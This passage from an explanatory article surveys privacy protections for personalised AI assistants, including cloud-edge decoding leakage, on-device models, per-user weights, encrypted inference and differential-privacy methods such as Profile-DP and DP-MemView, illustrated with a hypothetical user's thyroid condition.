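The question revealed far more than the reply added. Paraphrasing the question made little difference, because its subject, not its wording, revealed the attribute. P3 protects Ruth's history, but if she asks about levothyroxine, the provider sees the drug's name.

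The attacker also had less information than a real provider would. The provider knows its own draft, so it can see where the draft was cut off and what the device wrote instead. Changing "morning" to "afternoon" suggests that something in Ruth's history rules out mornings. Over months, a provider could combine such corrections, much as an outsider combines an assistant's choices. A dishonest provider could draft "since you take thyroid tablets" and see whether the device kept it. Salemi and Zamani tested neither possibility. Unless the user adds keywords, their masking also covers only details with a fixed format, so the small model could write the name of Ruth's ward into a reply that goes to the provider.

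The closest measurement is in *Auditing and Mitigating Privacy Leakage in Cloud-Edge Collaborative Decoding* (Zhang, Zou and colleagues, 2026). In one design the researchers tested, a small model on the device reads a private text, blends its predictions with the cloud model's, and sends each chosen token back to the cloud. The provider then looks at its own model's 100 most likely next tokens at every step. On 1,000 medical questions, 43.0% of the tokens in the key private phrases appeared in at least one of those lists. When the researchers had the cloud model reconstruct the private text from the lists, it recovered 39.2% of the words.

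These percentages probably overstate the leak. A reply could be up to 256 tokens long, so the lists together could cover up to 25,600 of the model's 151,643 tokens, including many that would come up in any medical answer. The main results don't include an attacker who sees only the question, so they don't show how much came from the device.

Zhang and colleagues also built a defence that avoids tokens favoured mainly by the private side. It cut the leak from 43.0% to 25.6%, but answer accuracy fell from 59.3% to 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A milder setting cut the leak to 40.4% and accuracy to 56.3%. When the device instead uploaded its probabilities and the cloud chose the token, the leak was larger without the defence (56.6%), but the defence cut it by about three-quarters and lowered accuracy by at most 0.2 points.

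Other systems divide the work between device and cloud differently. *CoSteer* (2025) compares the small model's predictions with and without the personal context, and uses the difference to steer the cloud model. In *SpecSteer* (Lv, Liang and colleagues, 2026), the device drafts text and the cloud model checks it, which made generation 2.36 times as fast as standard methods. But *SpecSteer* can send the provider wording from a model that has read the history, including drafts that the user never sees.

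### Running everything on the device

A model that runs entirely on Ruth's phone sends the provider nothing, so the provider can't learn from her questions or corrections. The drawback is the lower quality of small models. Lv and colleagues gave models of 0.6B and 1.5B parameters access to users' histories through retrieval, extra training or both, and compared them with 32B models that had no information about the user. The large models scored higher on 22 of 24 measurements of word overlap with the users' own texts.

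The gap depends heavily on model size. In Salemi and Zamani's test, the 4B Gemma model with the history scored 0.535, close to the 12B model without it (0.546), and did better on questions about arts and entertainment. Someone with a powerful computer could run the 14B Qwen model with the full history and get the 0.492 in the table without using a provider. This takes 32.4 GB of graphics memory, more than most personal computers have, and 20.2 seconds per reply. All these models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer small models should do better, but so should newer large ones.

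A local model protects the history only from the provider. Outsiders can still infer things about the user from the emails it writes or the restaurants it books, and anyone who unlocks the phone can read the stored history.

### Per-user weights

Extra weights trained on one user's data suit a device because they take up none of the model's input. Kim, Shin and Kim found that such weights did better than one retrieved item at tagging films, but worse on three writing tasks. On the tweet-rewording task, word overlap with the user's own text was 0.527 without personalisation, 0.529 with the weights and 0.553 with one retrieved item. They treat weights trained on one person as an upper limit, but only when the person has written enough, which few people have.

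Weights also need as much protection as the text behind them. *LoRA-Leak* tested 15 attacks for telling whether a given text was used to train such weights, and reached an AUC of 0.775. These attacks work better when the attacker can compare the adapted model with the original, which anyone can do for an open-weight model. Someone who suspected that Ruth had written a particular sentence about her tablets could use her weights to check. A provider that received the weights could also question the adapted model directly, so the argument about disguised profiles applies here too.

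### Computing on encrypted text

Homomorphic encryption lets a server compute on encrypted data and return an encrypted result that only the user can decrypt. The argument about questioning profiles would not apply, because the provider could run its own questions on Ruth's encrypted profile but couldn't read the answers. The provider could still learn how long her messages were.

Running a model on encrypted text is slow. With the system described in *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a model with 8B parameters takes 21.6 seconds to process 128 encrypted tokens on eight professional graphics cards, or 85.3 seconds on one. Those 128 tokens are about 95 words, slightly more than Ruth's three messages. The times cover only reading the input, so writing a reply would add to them.

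Systems that use encryption or split the calculation between several parties are still too slow for larger models. Das, Azad and Saxena (2026) reviewed 62 such systems in *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference*. The largest model any of them had run under conventional protection had 13B parameters, and the researchers estimate that a 70B model would need minutes to hours per token.

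### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy leaves the data readable but makes them partly random. A randomised procedure M satisfies it, with strength ε, if for any two inputs x and x′ that it should keep apart, and for every possible output y:

Pr[M(x) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = y]

With ε = 0, the output is equally likely for both inputs and reveals nothing. As ε grows, the output can depend more on the input. Seeing the output can multiply an observer's odds in favour of either input by at most e^ε, where e is about 2.718.

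*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) describes two properties of differential privacy that matter for a stored profile. No later processing of an output can weaken its privacy guarantee, and t separate outputs that are each ε-differentially private are together (t × ε)-differentially private.

The simplest example is randomised response. Suppose Ruth's device has to report whether she prefers short replies, and ε = 1. It tells the truth with probability

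e / (1 + e) = 2.718 / 3.718 = 0.73

and gives the opposite answer with probability 0.27. A "yes" is then 2.7 times as likely from someone with the preference as from someone without it, which is exactly the limit. If one user in ten has the preference, seeing a "yes" raises the chance that Ruth does from 10% to 23%.

This works well for statistics. Suppose 3,000 of 10,000 users prefer short replies. About 2,190 of them will truthfully report "yes", and so will about 1,880 of the others by chance, making about 4,070 in total. The provider knows the error rate and can correct for it:

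(0.407 − 0.269) / (0.731 − 0.269) = 0.30

The estimate will usually be within two percentage points of the truth, because random errors largely cancel out over 10,000 people. But individual answers can still be wrong, so if the provider used them to personalise replies, about 2,700 people would get the opposite of what they wanted. Less noise would reduce that number, but it would also reveal more about each person.

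It also matters whether the device draws one noisy answer and keeps it or draws a new one each time. The table assumes 16 conversations.

| What the device sends | Total ε | Chance that the majority answer is true | Largest possible change in the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same noisy answer 16 times | 1 | 73% | 2.7 times |
| 16 fresh noisy answers | 16 | 97% | 8.9 million times |

The odds would change most if all 16 fresh answers agreed. Typically about 12 would be true and four false, which still multiplies the odds by about 3,000. A provider learns no more from the fixed answer by asking a thousand times than by asking once. But if that answer is wrong, Ruth gets long replies every time.

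A real profile contains many facts, and protecting all of them together uses up the limit quickly. Releasing ten preferences at ε = 1 each gives a combined ε of 10. Conversations are even harder to protect. *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) argues that a formal guarantee for an entire conversation would require so much noise that the text would lose most of its usefulness.

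### Adding noise to a personal profile

Recent systems therefore add noise to a small part of the process. One option is to randomise the similarity scores used to choose which records to retrieve. In the *ScoreShield* (2026) experiments, this kept part of the benefit of retrieval, but only with relatively weak privacy settings.

Li, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Profile-DP*, add noise only to facts that the user wants to withhold. Software on the device replaces each one with a category from a public list, such as a broad occupational group, and deletes facts for which it has no list. It picks categories at random but favours those closest in meaning to the truth. If s is a category's similarity to the true value, from 0 to 1, the chance of picking it is proportional to:

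e^(ε × s / 2)

Suppose the software disguises Ruth's job by picking one of ten occupational groups, and the right group has a similarity of 0.9 while the others have 0.6 (invented figures). At ε = 1, it picks the right group 11% of the time, barely above the 10% expected by chance. At ε = 32, it picks the right group 93% of the time, but the formal privacy guarantee is then almost meaningless.

Li and colleagues tested the method on 500 real requests with user profiles and synthetic choices about what to share, at total ε values from 2 to 8,192. Their fuller version kept 89% of the facts users had agreed to share, and at most 35% of the withheld facts were still recognisable in the released profile. At the same level of disclosure, methods that rewrote the whole profile kept at most 18% of the shared facts. The fuller version lost the other 11% partly because it also disguises shared facts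 that would reveal withheld ones. For example, an exact job title can reveal a work history.

A model compared the replies to 100 of the requests with replies written from the full profile, and on average it showed almost no preference. But it judged how well the replies did the task, without checking whether they used the personal facts correctly. An attacker could still guess many withheld facts from the request and the shared facts, and the guarantee doesn't cover such guesses. The fuller version may draw new noise for each request, so its privacy losses add up. A simpler version can reuse one noisy profile for every task.

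DP-MemView, a system by Kim, Min and colleagues, uses a trusted program to read the user's memory and pick one of a fixed set of instructions for the model, such as giving advice that suits someone watching their blood sugar. The system adds noise to this choice, and the model never sees the records. Each choice that depends on a sensitive attribute counts towards a fixed limit for that attribute. Once the limit is reached, the program gives only a generic instruction.

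With a limit of ε = 2 over 16 questions, the classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 to 0.490, no better than guessing. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B. A model scored the replies from 0 to 1 on how well they met the user's particular needs, how often they catered to an attribute the user didn't have, and how good they were overall.

| What the model receives | Classifier's AUC | Needs met | Unjustified personalisation | Overall quality |
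|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic instruction only | 0.500 | 0.426 | 0.044 | 0.877 |
| DP-MemView | 0.490 | 0.506 | 0.119 | 0.877 |
| Text of the relevant records | 0.842 | 0.521 | 0.136 | 0.775 |

DP-MemView kept most of the small gain in meeting users' needs. Its overall quality was the same as that of an assistant that ignored the memory, and its replies catered more often to an attribute the user didn't have. The formal guarantee is also weaker than the classifier's failure suggests. At ε = 2, an observer's odds can increase by a factor of up to 7.4, enough to raise a suspicion from 10% to 45%.

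The guarantee depends on someone listing every record that could reveal the attribute. If the list for Ruth's thyroid condition left out her complaint about sleeping badly, the guarantee would not cover replies based on that complaint. It protects her from outside apps but not from whoever runs the trusted program, so that program would have to run on her own device to keep the memory from the provider.

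The limit is also a problem in long-term use. In the main test, DP-MemView could make only three choices per attribute before it fell back on the generic instruction. Someone who used the assistant for years would soon reach that limit and then get generic answers on that subject, unless the developer raised the limit and weakened the privacy guarantee.
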